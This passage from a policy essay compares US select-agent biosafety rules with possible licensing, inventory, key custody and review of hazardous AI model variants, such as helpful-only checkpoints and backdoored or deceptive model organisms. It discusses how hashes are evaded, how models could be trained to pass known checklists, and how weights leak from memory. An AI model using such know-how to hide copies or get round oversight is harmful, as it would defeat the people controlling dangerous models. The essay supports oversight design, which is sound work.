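- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, if it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control;
- making DNA with the genes for select toxins so potent that less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight kills half of the animals exposed;
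- combining SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, with genes that made the original SARS virus virulent, or the reverse.

The rule also prohibits possessing the products of such an experiment without approval, so someone who receives a drug-resistant plague strain from a colleague needs approval to keep it, even though the colleague made it.

The regulations have barely changed in recent years. A rule proposed in January 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) would have added checks on BSL-3 facilities, a duty to report discoveries of select agents and a requirement for restricted experiments. None of these was in the regulations for human pathogens as of 18 August 2026. The latest amendment, from December 2024, changed only the lists and their exclusions. The gain-of-function policy of July 2026 works through federal funding and did not change these regulations.

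Laboratories sometimes hold select agents without being registered, a weakness that the proposed duty to report discoveries would address. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a training company's summary of an official notice, mentions at least 100 such discoveries since 2003, but the number of undiscovered cases is unclear.

### Whether the program works

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the select-agent program has probably made the country safer. Before it existed, the United States had no national rules on using these agents. From 2003 to 2016, the program suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 entities for serious violations. About 300 entities were registered in 2016, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya call the proportion reasonably high.

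It looks lower when spread over time. If about 300 entities were registered throughout those 14 years, the program suspended or revoked about one registration for every 420 years of registered work. Laboratories could have behaved well because of the rules, they could have behaved well anyway, or inspectors could have been lenient. The ten cases do show that the program was willing to stop work at some laboratories that broke the rules.

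The figures on restricted experiments are better evidence. From January 2014 to December 2021, CDC received 113 requests about potentially restricted experiments. Only 20 met the definition, and CDC denied 8 of these because they could have compromised the control of disease in people. The rule's effect is easier to see here than with inspections because each denial was for a specific experiment that someone wanted to do, although a denial doesn't show that the experiment would have caused harm.

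The other 93 requests suggest that researchers often asked when they did not need to, either out of caution or because the boundary was unclear. The total was still manageable for the agency, at about 14 requests a year. Only nine entities, or 3% of those registered, proposed or conducted restricted experiments.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that their evaluations are their own judgements, based on what they could find in the time they had. They interviewed three former CDC officials with experience of the program, all of whom thought that registration worked. People who ran a program are likely to think well of it, but one of the three, who now has a senior post at a laboratory that the program inspects, still called registration necessary. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also say that some of their lessons for AI do not rest on evidence from the program. Some are proposals that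 AI experts already favoured, for which the program is merely an interesting model.

### What it costs research

The official at the inspected laboratory also described the main drawback. One of her researchers was facing a wait of about a year before starting work with select agents. Another interviewee knew a professor of infectious diseases who avoided these agents because of the rules, and believed most researchers avoid them too.

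Surveys from 2004 and 2005 give some support to these complaints. More than 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. These answers date from the program's first years, when laboratories were still adapting. A 2015 literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the program had held back innovation.

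Unclear species boundaries have also led to the destruction of useful microbial collections, with 13 documented cases by 2016. Biologists do not always agree on where one microbial species ends and the next begins, so a laboratory may not know whether a sample is on the list. AI researchers might likewise delete old model organisms if they were unsure which ones needed a licence. Deleting a deceptive model is safe, but it prevents other researchers from checking the published results.

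### Licensing research instead of release

Most licensing schemes take effect when a company wants to sell a product. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, Anderljung and colleagues described the select-agent program as unusual because it also covers research. Anderson-Samways and Acharya build on this by treating the program as a precedent for requiring developers to get a licence before training a high-risk model. They would require licences only for the highest-risk models, because a wider rule could stifle innovation and protect the market power of the leading companies.

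The argument is stronger for hazardous variants than for frontier models in general. A regulator that acted only at release could examine most frontier models eventually, though perhaps too late. It would never see a helpful-only checkpoint or a deceptive model organism, because nobody plans to release them.

But waiting a year would be much more harmful in AI. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. A developer that waited a year for permission to test a helpful-only version of a model would get its results long after it had replaced that model. The licence would therefore have to cover kinds of work in advance, as a select-agent certificate covers named activities, instead of covering one checkpoint at a time. The regulator could still require individual approval for a short list of the most dangerous modifications.

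Anderson-Samways and Acharya also conclude that federal inspectors can understand a difficult technical field. Select-agent inspectors overwhelmingly have relevant advanced degrees, many of them PhDs. But their skills vary, and one interviewee complained that some come straight from university and start after five days of training. The paper recommends continuous training and outside experts who advise inspectors without replacing them.

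This may be hard to copy, since AI companies pay far more than the government does. But a regulator that licensed only a handful of frontier developers would need few inspectors, so it could afford to pay them unusually well. Congress would have to allow this, but that seems easier than persuading Congress to create the regulator.

### A list for things that do not exist yet

Like the biosafety standards that Hadshar criticised, the select-agent program relies on a list, which misses new threats. All three interviewees agreed that the program handles these threats poorly. The problem seems worse for AI, because every hazardous model variant is new. A list of named models would be out of date as soon as somebody fine-tuned one of them.

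Predicting the danger in each case is also difficult. In 2010, a National Research Council committee considered whether regulators could replace the list with predictions from an organism's genetic sequence. It concluded that such predictions would not be reliable enough for regulation for decades, and suggested that officials could instead flag sequences that might contribute to a threat. Anderson-Samways and Acharya say the equivalent for AI would be to flag warning signs such as unusual training data or unusual fine-tuning.

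They prefer the Canadian system, which combines a list with case-by-case assessment. Canadian laboratories need a licence to work with human pathogens in general. Those that do research must also submit a plan for controlling the risks, including misuse of a modified pathogen. Staff must tell the licence holder and the biological safety officer about any work that could make a pathogen more virulent or easier to transmit. Canada also has a list of agents subject to stricter rules, but they account for only 0.2% of regulated work.

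The Canadian system sounds better than the American one, but the evidence that it works better is thin. The paper cites praise from other experts in *Science* and the weak impression of an interviewee who had never worked in Canada. It does not compare the two countries' accidents or the experiments each one stopped.

Case-by-case assessment also requires expertise. One interviewee thought American officials feared that they lacked it and that CDC might be liable if it misjudged a risk. With a checklist, CDC can say that the laboratory should have followed it. An AI regulator would be tempted to use checklists for the same reasons, but AI developers could train their models to pass any checklist they had seen. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest keeping such tests secret and changing them often.

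Lists are more useful for model variants than this criticism suggests if they name modifications rather than models. The restricted-experiments rule already partly does this. It lists the act of adding drug resistance, together with the kind of organism that makes this dangerous, rather than every resistant strain that somebody might create.

A similar rule for AI could require approval to remove the refusals from any model above a certain level of capability, or to train any model for hazardous biology. In the earlier worked example, this rule would cover the helpful-only model and the biology model, but not the small backdoored and misaligned models. Leaving those small models out of a national licence seems right, since a local reviewer can decide which systems they may connect to.

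The rules on weakened strains would also help. A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a strain from the regulations if it no longer poses a severe threat. If anyone restores the strain's virulence, it is regulated again. Similarly, a published model could need no licence while its safeguards were intact, but any version without them would need one. This would work much better for a model that only its developer can modify than for one that anybody can download.

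Even a good list of modifications would have gaps. Britain requires a risk assessment before laboratories genetically modify a pathogen, but its rules appear not to cover research that makes a virus more dangerous by repeatedly passing it through an organism. Similarly, an AI rule that covered only fine-tuning would not apply to people who make a model more dangerous by giving it better tools.

### Ten licensees or ten thousand

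The select-agent program works with 230 entities, a manageable number. If an AI regulator inspected its licensees at the same rate, 196 inspections a year for every 230 licensees, it would make about nine inspections a year for ten frontier developers. It would have to make about 8,500 a year if 10,000 groups were fine-tuning public models in ways that needed a licence.

Finding these groups would be even harder. Work with plague bacteria requires a laboratory, samples and suppliers, yet the authorities still came across select agents at unregistered sites. Anyone can download gpt-oss and fine-tune it on rented computers. A careful university group would probably apply for a licence, but someone who wanted a weapon would not.

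This limits what a licence can achieve. Licensing could still control the variants of unreleased frontier models, because a few companies hold the weights. For public models, the last practical chance to prevent misuse comes before publication. After that, a licence would mostly add paperwork for honest researchers. A variant that took scarce data or expertise to make, like the biology model, may be an exception.

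### What existing law allows

Nobody can register an AI model under the present select-agent rules, because they define a biological agent as a microorganism, an infectious substance or a component of either, and model weights are none of these. It is less clear whether the health department could use the underlying statute to regulate models that help people make such agents.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of American laws by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), considers this question. It examines a section of the 2002 bioterrorism act that tells the department to set "safeguard and security measures" to keep select agents away from terrorists and other criminals. The department has used this power only to regulate transfers, but the wording is broad, and another legal article argued that it would allow the department to make DNA suppliers screen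 their orders.

On an extremely broad reading, the department could argue that terrorists might obtain a select agent by making it with an AI model's help, and could then require a licence for such models. LawAI thinks the department might be able to oversee advanced models for drug discovery or gene editing, though not frontier models in general. It doubts this will happen, because the department reads its own powers far more narrowly. Courts would also probably find that a licensing scheme based on this section alone exceeded the department's authority.

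This seems right, and the problem is even simpler for hazardous variants. The section is about access to pathogens and toxins, so no reading of it could cover a model that inserts security flaws into code.

LawAI puts the select-agent program last among the laws it considers. It sees more promise in export controls, conditions on federal funding and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry. President Biden used that act in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their most powerful models and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. LawAI concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing AI models would need new legislation.

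Even a new law might face an objection that pathogen rules don't, because publishing software can count as speech. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption code. LawAI thinks the case for restricting model weights may be stronger than it was for encryption code, since weights tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. Requiring a licence to hold a dangerous checkpoint privately would probably be easier to defend in court than banning its publication.

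### RAND's alternatives to a full licence

Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe four ways to improve security at AI developers. The table summarises their estimates.

| Approach | Who takes part | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards enforced by the government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium |
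| Certification run by the industry | Volunteers | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | None |

The first approach is much like select-agent registration. A developer would register its model and assess the risks, and the government would assign a tier. The developer would then submit a security plan, and inspectors would review it. A new institute in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could suspend operations. Unlike a select-agent certificate, this licence would mainly cover protection against theft, compromise and misuse, so it would not determine which experiments a developer may do.

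Authorisation for federal use would be easier to introduce, because it would rely on purchasing rules rather than a new act of Congress. But a developer could avoid it by giving up federal customers. It might also cover only the product the government buys, not a helpful-only version of the same model.

The fourth approach is the weakest overall, but one part of it would help with hazardous variants. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to the government's penetration tests and personnel vetting. A company could then vet the few people who handle its most dangerous checkpoints, without waiting for Congress to decide whether everyone else needs a licence.

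## Inventory, transfer and destruction when the hazardous material is a file

A registered laboratory must be able to tell an inspector which select agents it holds, where they are and what became of those it no longer has. These requirements work reasonably well for vials in a freezer but are much harder to apply to model weights, because anyone who can read a file can usually copy it.

### Counting vials instead of organisms

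The Code of Federal Regulations requires laboratories to keep an inventory of the select agents in long-term storage. Laboratories count containers rather than organisms, because bacteria multiply and a count of them would soon be wrong. For each agent, the laboratory must record the strain, the number of vials it acquired, when and from whom it acquired them, and the room and freezer where it keeps them. It must also record who took a vial out, why, and who put it back.

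Material in an ongoing experiment counts as working stock and needs no inventory entry. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022) suggests a limit of about 30 days, after which any remaining culture normally belongs in the inventory. Related samples, such as 14 vials of lung tissue from one mouse experiment, can share an entry under a single reference number if the record gives the total and staff note each vial they remove.

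Toxins do not multiply, so laboratories record how much they hold. They must update the quantity in each vial after every use, even for working stock.

Counting vials can miss a theft. In one of the guidance's examples, someone takes out a vial of concentrated bacteria, uses it to start several cultures and puts it back. The number of vials is the same afterwards, and it would be the same if that person had started one more culture to take home. The rules therefore also require a laboratory to keep a list of everyone with approved access, and a log of every entry to the areas that contain agents, with the date, the time and the name of any escort.

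A laboratory must recount its stored agents when a collection moves. It must also recount everything under a lead researcher's control when that researcher arrives or leaves, or when one of their agents goes missing. It must explain any discrepancy in writing, and inspectors can have sealed archive boxes opened to count the vials.

### Transfers and destruction

A laboratory can't send a select agent to another until CDC or APHIS has approved the transfer, and both need a registration that covers the agent. The approval lasts 30 days. Someone with approved access must pack the agent, and the recipient must return a completed form within two business days of receipt. If the package has not arrived within 48 hours of the expected time, the recipient must tell the authorities immediately. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a researcher who carries the package by hand needs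 the same approval, and a package delivered to the right building does not count as received until the intended recipient has it.

Small amounts of toxin are exempt. The Code of Federal Regulations' *HHS select agents and toxins* sets the limit at 1 milligram per researcher for botulinum neurotoxins and 1,000 milligrams for ricin. No agency has to approve a transfer of an exempt amount, but the sender must document who the recipient is and why they have a legitimate need. A rule like this would suit the least dangerous model variants. A university that sent its small backdoored model to another group would record the recipient and the purpose but would not need permission.

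The regulations also exempt some unwanted by-products. Researchers who grow botulinum bacteria inevitably produce toxin, but they do not have to account for it if they never extract or purify it, and make it harmless and dispose of it within 30 days of starting the culture. A similar rule for early model checkpoints could exempt those that developers delete within 30 days and require a full record of any that somebody wants to keep.

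When a laboratory no longer has a stored agent, it must record whether staff used it up, transferred it or destroyed it. The laboratory needs more evidence if staff inactivated the agent, which means killing it while preserving features useful for research. Staff must use a validated procedure and test whether anything still grows. The lead researcher then signs a certificate, and a copy goes with the material whenever it moves. *Records*, the Department of Agriculture's version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, is almost identical.

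GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), a report by the audit office of Congress, concluded that nobody knows how many times inactivation failed between 2003 and 2015. A key reason was that the select agent program's reporting form did not require laboratories to identify such failures.

The AI equivalent of inactivation would be training a backdoor out of a model and then transferring the model as harmless. At present, no one could honestly sign a certificate that the backdoor is gone, because testers can't try every prompt that might trigger it. A biologist can check whether inactivation worked by trying to grow the organism.

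### The smallpox vials of 2014

On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing out a cold room on the NIH campus in Maryland before his laboratory moved. He found 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him, containing 327 sealed glass vials, six of them labeled as smallpox virus. CDC found smallpox DNA in the vials, then tried to grow the virus in cells to see whether it was still alive. The virus grew from two of the six, according to a briefing in ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents*.

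Judging by their labels, the vials dated from 1946 to 1964, so the live virus was at least 50 years old. The building dated from 1968, so somebody must have moved the boxes in. The FDA never found out who made the vials or how they got there (FDA, 2016). The scientist had used the cold room since 1992 and remembered that it was not empty when he started.

FDA had at least two good opportunities to find the smallpox samples. After the world eradicated smallpox, WHO asked laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to one of two official repositories, in the United States and Russia. In 2003, laboratories had to register their select agents. FDA did not take a complete inventory either time, and it concluded that no single person had been responsible for the shared room.

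NIH, which owned the building, asked a panel to review the incident. Bernard adds in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel to Review the 2014 Smallpox Virus* that NIH had failed to account for all its select agents in 2003 and that neither agency had a policy on abandoned material. It was also unclear which agency was responsible for what. The panel saw no sign of malicious intent, and the vials harmed nobody.

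The response that day was not much better than the inventory. About five hours passed before anyone called NIH's select-agent official. Two FDA staff then put the 12 boxes into a larger cardboard box and sealed it with packing tape, and one of them carried it to another building by herself. This broke the rules on packaging and transfer. CDC destroyed the smallpox vials the following February while WHO officials watched.

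Tom Frieden, then CDC director, said in Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* that the problem was "not in the creation of the materials but in the inventory control". That seems right, and the weakness extended well beyond one cold room. GAO checked whether federal policies on high-containment laboratories covered six key elements, including inventory control. Of the eight departments it reviewed, five had policies that omitted at least one element and three had no policy.

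The smallpox vials had no owner, so nobody entered them in an inventory, and any recount based on the existing records would have missed them too. AI developers could easily make the same mistake if a researcher trains a deceptive model, saves it to a shared drive and leaves the company a year later. FDA now requires one named person to be responsible for each storage unit, and departing scientists must destroy their agents or transfer them to a new owner; both rules would work just as well for files.

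Developers can also take inventory faster than FDA, which needed months to check all its storage areas. Software can search every disk on a company's network for files that look like model weights, and a developer could run that search every night. It would miss encrypted files and any laptop that was switched off.

The panel also warned that standard laboratory practice can later become a major public health risk. Keeping smallpox in a laboratory was normal in 1950. A checkpoint could similarly become more dangerous if researchers found a better way to draw out its abilities, so an inventory should include some checkpoints that nobody considers dangerous yet.

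### What copying changes

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory audit would not reveal the theft as it would a missing vial. Biologists already face a version of this problem, because someone can start a new culture from a stored vial. But that person still needs a laboratory to grow the culture and some skill to keep it alive, and it may mutate. A copy of a file is exact, costs almost nothing to make and can itself be copied without loss.

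Files also multiply without anyone intending it. If a researcher fine-tunes a model for 10,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, the run produces 20 checkpoints. If the storage system keeps three copies of every file in case a disk fails, and a backup service keeps a fourth, there are 80 files, and the researcher may know about only 20 of them. The rule for the mouse tissue would help here, because all 20 checkpoints could share a reference number. Counting the places from which a person can open each file would be more useful than counting its copies, which is not worth doing because the storage system changes the number automatically.

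The exemption for working stock would not work well for model weights. Laboratory staff normally use up a culture in an experiment or throw it away, but running a model does not use up its weights. A temporary copy on a research server will still be there in five years unless somebody deletes it. For this purpose, weights are more like toxins, which laboratories must record from the start.

A model sent over a network can arrive within minutes, which leaves no time for the checks that a courier allows. A rule about packages that are 48 hours late would be pointless. Advance approval would still work, and software could enforce it by blocking the transfer until a second person agreed. Confirming receipt would be easier than in biology, because the recipient's computer could automatically check that every byte had arrived.

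Pathogens do not reliably decay with age, since two of the smallpox vials still contained live virus after half a century. A file can last indefinitely if someone keeps copying it to new disks. Laboratories must keep their records for three years after an agent's final disposition, which seems too short for weights because a stolen copy could turn up much later in perfect condition.

Destruction rules are the hardest to adapt to files. When a user deletes a file, most computers only mark the space as free, and the data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. A company can shred the disk while an inspector watches. That proves one copy is gone, but nobody can prove there isn't another on a backup tape or a former employee's laptop. Nobody could prove in 1980 that every unofficial smallpox vial was gone either, and some did remain. But someone had to make and store each vial, whereas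 anyone with access to a file can duplicate it in minutes.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot undo the release, because others can copy and redistribute the file indefinitely (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

### What a file fingerprint can identify

An inspector who finds a large file on a server first needs to establish whether it is one of the models in the inventory. The standard tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file produces a hash that looks completely different.

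Different files could in theory share a hash, but this is too unlikely to matter. Among *n* different files, the probability that any two share a hash by accident is about *n*²/2^257, or roughly 4 in 10^60 for a billion files. A developer could therefore list the hash of every hazardous variant in its inventory, and inspectors could search for exact copies without needing to understand the models.

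The sensitivity that makes a hash reliable also makes it easy to evade. Each of these changes would produce a new hash:

- **Compression.** Storing each number less precisely makes the file smaller and changes almost every byte, while the model behaves much as before.
- **Merging.** Someone can average a model's weights with those of a related model, and the result may keep the dangerous behaviour.
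- **Further training.** Even a few steps of fine-tuning alter the numbers slightly.

A thief would not need to do even this much, because adding one meaningless byte to the end of the file changes its hash. Hashes therefore help honest people keep accurate records and find forgotten copies, but they are nearly useless against someone who wants to hide a file.

Biologists have less of this problem because they identify an organism by how closely it resembles a known strain. An anthrax bacterium with a few mutations is still anthrax, and the regulations explicitly cover genetically modified select agents. Model weights can be identified in a similar way, since software can compare two models number by number and a lightly fine-tuned model usually stays close to the one it came from. This comparison shows where a model came from but is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, since a helpful-only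 version and the commercial product may both be close to the same parent. It also fails if someone trains a new model from scratch on the old one's answers, because the new model may behave like the old one without sharing any of its weights.

### A genome sequence is information, but a virus is not

A pathogen's genome sequence is the closest biological equivalent to a file of model weights. Both are data that anyone can copy and that contain what is needed to make something dangerous. The select-agent rules regulate the DNA or RNA molecule but not the sequence data.

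The select agent list includes nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) that can produce an infectious form of any listed virus. A laboratory that holds such a molecule must register and keep an inventory, even if it has no virus. Whether a molecule qualifies depends on the virus, because some viruses' genetic material can start an infection on its own once inside a cell, while others also need certain proteins. The reconstructed 1918 influenza virus is listed if it can replicate and contains coding sequences from all eight gene segments.

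None of this applies to sequence data. The rules even depend on sequences being public. Laboratories may identify a strain in their inventory by its number in GenBank, a public database that NIH runs. For one group of toxins from sea snails, the regulation prints the amino-acid sequence to show which versions it covers.

The arrangement makes sense because turning a sequence into a virus takes a lot of work. Someone has to order or make the DNA, assemble it correctly and get living cells to produce the virus, which requires equipment, materials and considerable skill. Each step gives the authorities a chance to intervene. But the work is getting easier. In 2014, WHO's advisers on smallpox research discussed the risk that a terrorist could synthesize the virus, in which case destroying the last official vials would not rule out its return.

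Downloading the smallpox genome doesn't produce the virus, but a file of model weights is both a description of the hazard and almost the hazard itself. A person who has the file needs only suitable computer chips, which can be rented, and a program to run the model, which is usually free.

Weights therefore fit neither category in the select-agent rules. If a regulator treated them like a sequence, anyone could publish them. Treating them like a virus would require a count of containers, which would be of little use because someone can copy the weights and leave the container in place. An intermediate rule, like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data, could restrict new weights but not those already public.

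The rule on nucleic acids is still useful in one respect, because it depends on what a molecule "can produce". A rule that covered only complete models would miss adapters, which do nothing until loaded with a base model. A better rule would cover any file that can produce a hazardous variant when combined with a publicly available model.

### Registries and access logs

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a database of advanced AI models, citing the select-agent program as one of several precedents. Developers would report a model's size, the computing power and data used in training, its security and its test results, and would check their entries twice a year. The proposal does not include licensing, but a developer that failed to register would face a fine based on its annual turnover, and businesses would have to verify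 that any frontier model they used was registered.

An inspector could use the proposed model registry to learn that a model exists and who is responsible for it, which is more than most governments know now. But the registry would do little to track hazardous variants. Developers would have to register a model only before deploying it publicly, which leaves out helpful-only checkpoints. To save work, they could also group related models into families and maintain information only on the most capable ones, so variants might not be listed separately. Small model organisms would fall below the registration threshold. These rules are reasonable for a registry of products, but a select-agent inventory lists the agents a laboratory has in storage, whether or not it plans to sell them.

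A register for hazardous variants would therefore have to be internal to the developer and open to inspectors. Most of the entries in a select-agent inventory have a workable equivalent:

| Select-agent record | Equivalent for a model variant |
|---|---|
| Strain | Base model, what researchers changed, and the hash |
| Number of vials | Number of places from which someone can open the file |
| Room and freezer | Storage account and its named owner |
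| Removal and return | Every time someone opens, copies or modifies the file |
| Toxin quantity after each use | Risk tier after each modification |
| Final disposition | Date of deletion, and any copies sent elsewhere |

The tier needs updating because a model can become more dangerous by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study which found that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and standard tests often miss the change. The Federal Select Agent Program's advice on labels is to presume that an agent is alive if the vial's label does not say whether it is dead. A developer could likewise presume that any checkpoint without a label lacks safeguards.

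An access log records what people did with the files listed in the register. Computers can keep a much better log than a laboratory can. A door log shows that a researcher was in the room for an hour, but a file log can show which file they opened and how much of it they read. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend such logs for pathogen data, with cryptographic signatures to prevent tampering. One common way to detect tampering is to include the hash of each entry in the next. If somebody changes an old entry, every later hash stops matching, and an inspector who kept a copy of a recent hash will notice.

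The main limitation of a log is its coverage. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a log is useful only if every tool and storage system feeds into it, and that organisations often resist this because of the administrative work. An inspector could see who opened a checkpoint on the company's own systems, but not what happened to the file after it reached a machine that was not connected to the log. A complete log of one system is therefore not evidence that no other copy exists.

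### Counting keys in place of copies

If a developer encrypts a hazardous variant, it can count keys instead of copies, and there may be only one or two keys. An encrypted file is unreadable without its key, which is typically 256 bits long, so it no longer matters much how many backups exist.

The key itself needs protection because it is only 32 bytes long and could leak in under three seconds, even over a connection limited to 100 bits per second. A small adapter would take three months to leak at that speed. Companies therefore keep important keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key internally and are designed never to release it. An inspector can count these devices much as one counts vials.

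A developer can also split a key between two people. It generates a random string *A* as long as the key *K*, computes *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, and gives one string to each person. The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but anyone with both can recover it by computing *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*. This is a stronger version of the rule that two people must approve access, because neither person could break it alone.

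Encryption also makes a model simpler to destroy. If the developer destroys every copy of the key, all the encrypted copies of the model become unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. An inspector could watch this, as WHO officials did with the smallpox vials.

Encrypting a model's weights and controlling the key is the best substitute for a vial count, but it has a serious gap. The weights have to be decrypted to run the model, so they are readable in the computer's memory for as long as anyone is using it. Someone who copies them from memory no longer needs the key, and destroying the key later will not affect that copy. The same is true of any readable copy that existed before the developer started encrypting, so the training system should encrypt each checkpoint as it saves it.

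Confidential computing would narrow the gap. It uses special hardware to hide data during processing, even from the system's administrators. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, academic researchers lack broad access to this hardware, and keeping sensitive data reliably hidden throughout a research project may be impossible. They are writing about pathogen data, but a researcher who wants to examine a model's internal workings would face the same difficulty.

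An inspector can use key custody to check how many authorised routes to the model there are, who used them and when the developer closed them, but not to rule out that someone kept an unauthorised copy.

### Watermarks and use without download

A watermark is a hidden identifier inside a file. If a developer shares a model organism with five universities, it can give each one a copy with slightly different weights. If a copy appears online, the developer can use those differences to tell which university it came from. Unlike a hash, a good watermark is supposed to survive small changes to the file.

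Bloomfield and colleagues describe watermarking for datasets and models, and concede that it is hard to keep a watermark intact through edits. They also want watermarks to be hard to forge, because otherwise a thief could plant one to incriminate somebody else. A watermark helps an inspector only after a leak, when it can identify the source. If no marked copy has turned up, that may mean that nobody leaked the model, or that whoever did has kept it secret. Still, researchers who know that their copy is traceable will probably take better care of it.

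It is safer not to hand out copies at all. WHO restricted the smallpox virus to two repositories, which left inspectors with two places to visit. Trusted research environments, where outside researchers never download the weights, would likewise leave inspectors with one official location, one register and one access log to check.

An inspector could verify a lot in such a system, including which jobs ran and which results left it, but would still have to trust the host, whose administrators can access the files. The host would also become a very attractive target, and a mistake there would affect everyone's models at once.

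Variants that are harder to replace justify more of these controls. The helpful-only version of an unreleased frontier model justifies hardware keys and a single host, and the biology model probably does too. Since anyone can cheaply rebuild the small backdoored model from a public one, it needs only an entry in the register, a clear label and a named owner, mainly so that nobody mistakes it for an ordinary coding assistant.

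## Review committees: who approves the work before it starts

At American universities, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) usually decides whether staff may make or use a dangerous organism. Since 1976, scientists at institutions with NIH funding have generally needed a committee's approval before altering the DNA of a laboratory organism, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022).

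### From submission to approval

NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 sets out the procedure:

1. The lead researcher assesses the risks, chooses the containment and precautions, and submits a protocol.
2. The committee makes its own risk assessment. It also considers the facilities, the procedures and the staff's training.
3. If the committee approves the work, it tells the researcher which biosafety level to use and what other conditions apply.
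4. The researcher must get approval for any change that could affect the original assessment before making it.
5. The committee, or somebody it appoints, periodically checks that the work still matches the approval.
6. After three years at most, the approval ends and the researcher must apply again from scratch.

The committee repeats the risk assessment because researchers know their own experiment best but also want it to go ahead. For example, UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures* require the assigned reviewer to first confirm that they have no conflict of interest and know enough about the science. A reviewer who can't confirm both must ask for a replacement.

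Each committee needs at least five members. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in its health and environment. The biosafety officer also votes if the institution works at BSL-3 or BSL-4. A member with a stake in a project may answer questions about it but may not take part in the decision.

A committee of this kind decides how staff can do an experiment safely and does not have to decide whether it is worth doing.

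### The current rules and the draft

The table compares the main review provisions, using NIH's own summary of the changes and its guidance on minutes.

| | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | All biohazards, including natural pathogens |
| Review by one member or a small group | Not allowed | Allowed for listed kinds of low-risk work |
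| Duration of approval | Periodic review | Three years at most |
| Institution's duty to NIH | Register the committee and update its details every year | Give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve, for up to four years |
| Minutes | Online for all meetings since 1 June 2025 | Online for at least five years, on a standard template |

Delegated review is the most useful change for designing a review system for AI. Under the policy, a single committee member could approve work with natural Risk Group 2 organisms, such as salmonella, or with well-understood cell lines. The member could refer difficult cases to the full committee and would have to report every approval to it. Natural Risk Group 1 organisms would need no review. An experiment with a newly discovered pathogen that has no recommended containment level would need approval from both NIH and the committee.

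NIH (2026) received conflicting advice while it was writing the draft. Members of the University of Chicago's committee said that a wider scope made sense given the risks. Participants in a meeting with campus safety managers warned that smaller institutions would struggle to adapt because they have fewer resources. Some microbiologists suggested giving local biosafety officers more autonomy instead of requiring NIH approval for certain experiments. The campaign group Biosafety Now asked for a policy that applies to everyone and has the force of law.

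Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and no final version had appeared by late November. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will probably apply until at least mid-2027.

### How well the committees work

In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond faxed 390 committees to ask for their minutes. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, described his investigation in *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). The article also quotes Mark Wheelis, a microbiologist at the University of California at Davis, who said the committees would have to become "a critical, authoritative review board rather than a rubber stamp" before they took on biosecurity as well.

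One critic's opinion from 2005 is weak evidence about committees today, but the rules left a lot to each institution then and still do. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* say that the Guidelines set no minimum number of meetings and that committees should meet as often as their duties require. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, which reports a national survey, describes "vast differences" among committees. Approval at one university may therefore mean much less than approval at another.

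Researchers have studied animal ethics committees more closely. These committees review experiments on animals and face similar pressures. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a Canadian study based on interviews with 28 committee members at four universities. The study found a bias towards institutional or scientific interests and concluded that heavy workloads may affect how committees review protocols. Another study, by a group that promotes alternatives to animal research, concluded that the committees had too many scientists. The paper points out that this second study never defined good performance, so it is hard to tell how the number of scientists affected the committees' work.

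Interviews can reveal a bias without showing how often it changes a decision, but the finding is unsurprising because most members of a university committee work with the people whose protocols they review. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) includes questions about how each institution identifies and handles conflicts of interest. A recusal rule covers obvious conflicts, such as a member reviewing their own project, but not a member's reluctance to annoy the head of the department.

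Outside members help only if they attend and others listen to them. On a committee of five, the three insiders can outvote the two outsiders. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, at least ensures that an outsider hears the discussion by requiring an unaffiliated member to be present before its committee can do business.

Public minutes are probably a better remedy. Until June 2025, institutions only had to provide them on request, so Hammond had to ask for them by fax. Now anyone can check whether a committee ever asks for changes. This is a better test of rubber-stamping than the approval rate, because a committee that approves everything may have first made researchers fix the dangerous parts.

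Laboratories without NIH money remain a gap, since the draft policy would only encourage them to follow it.

### The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research

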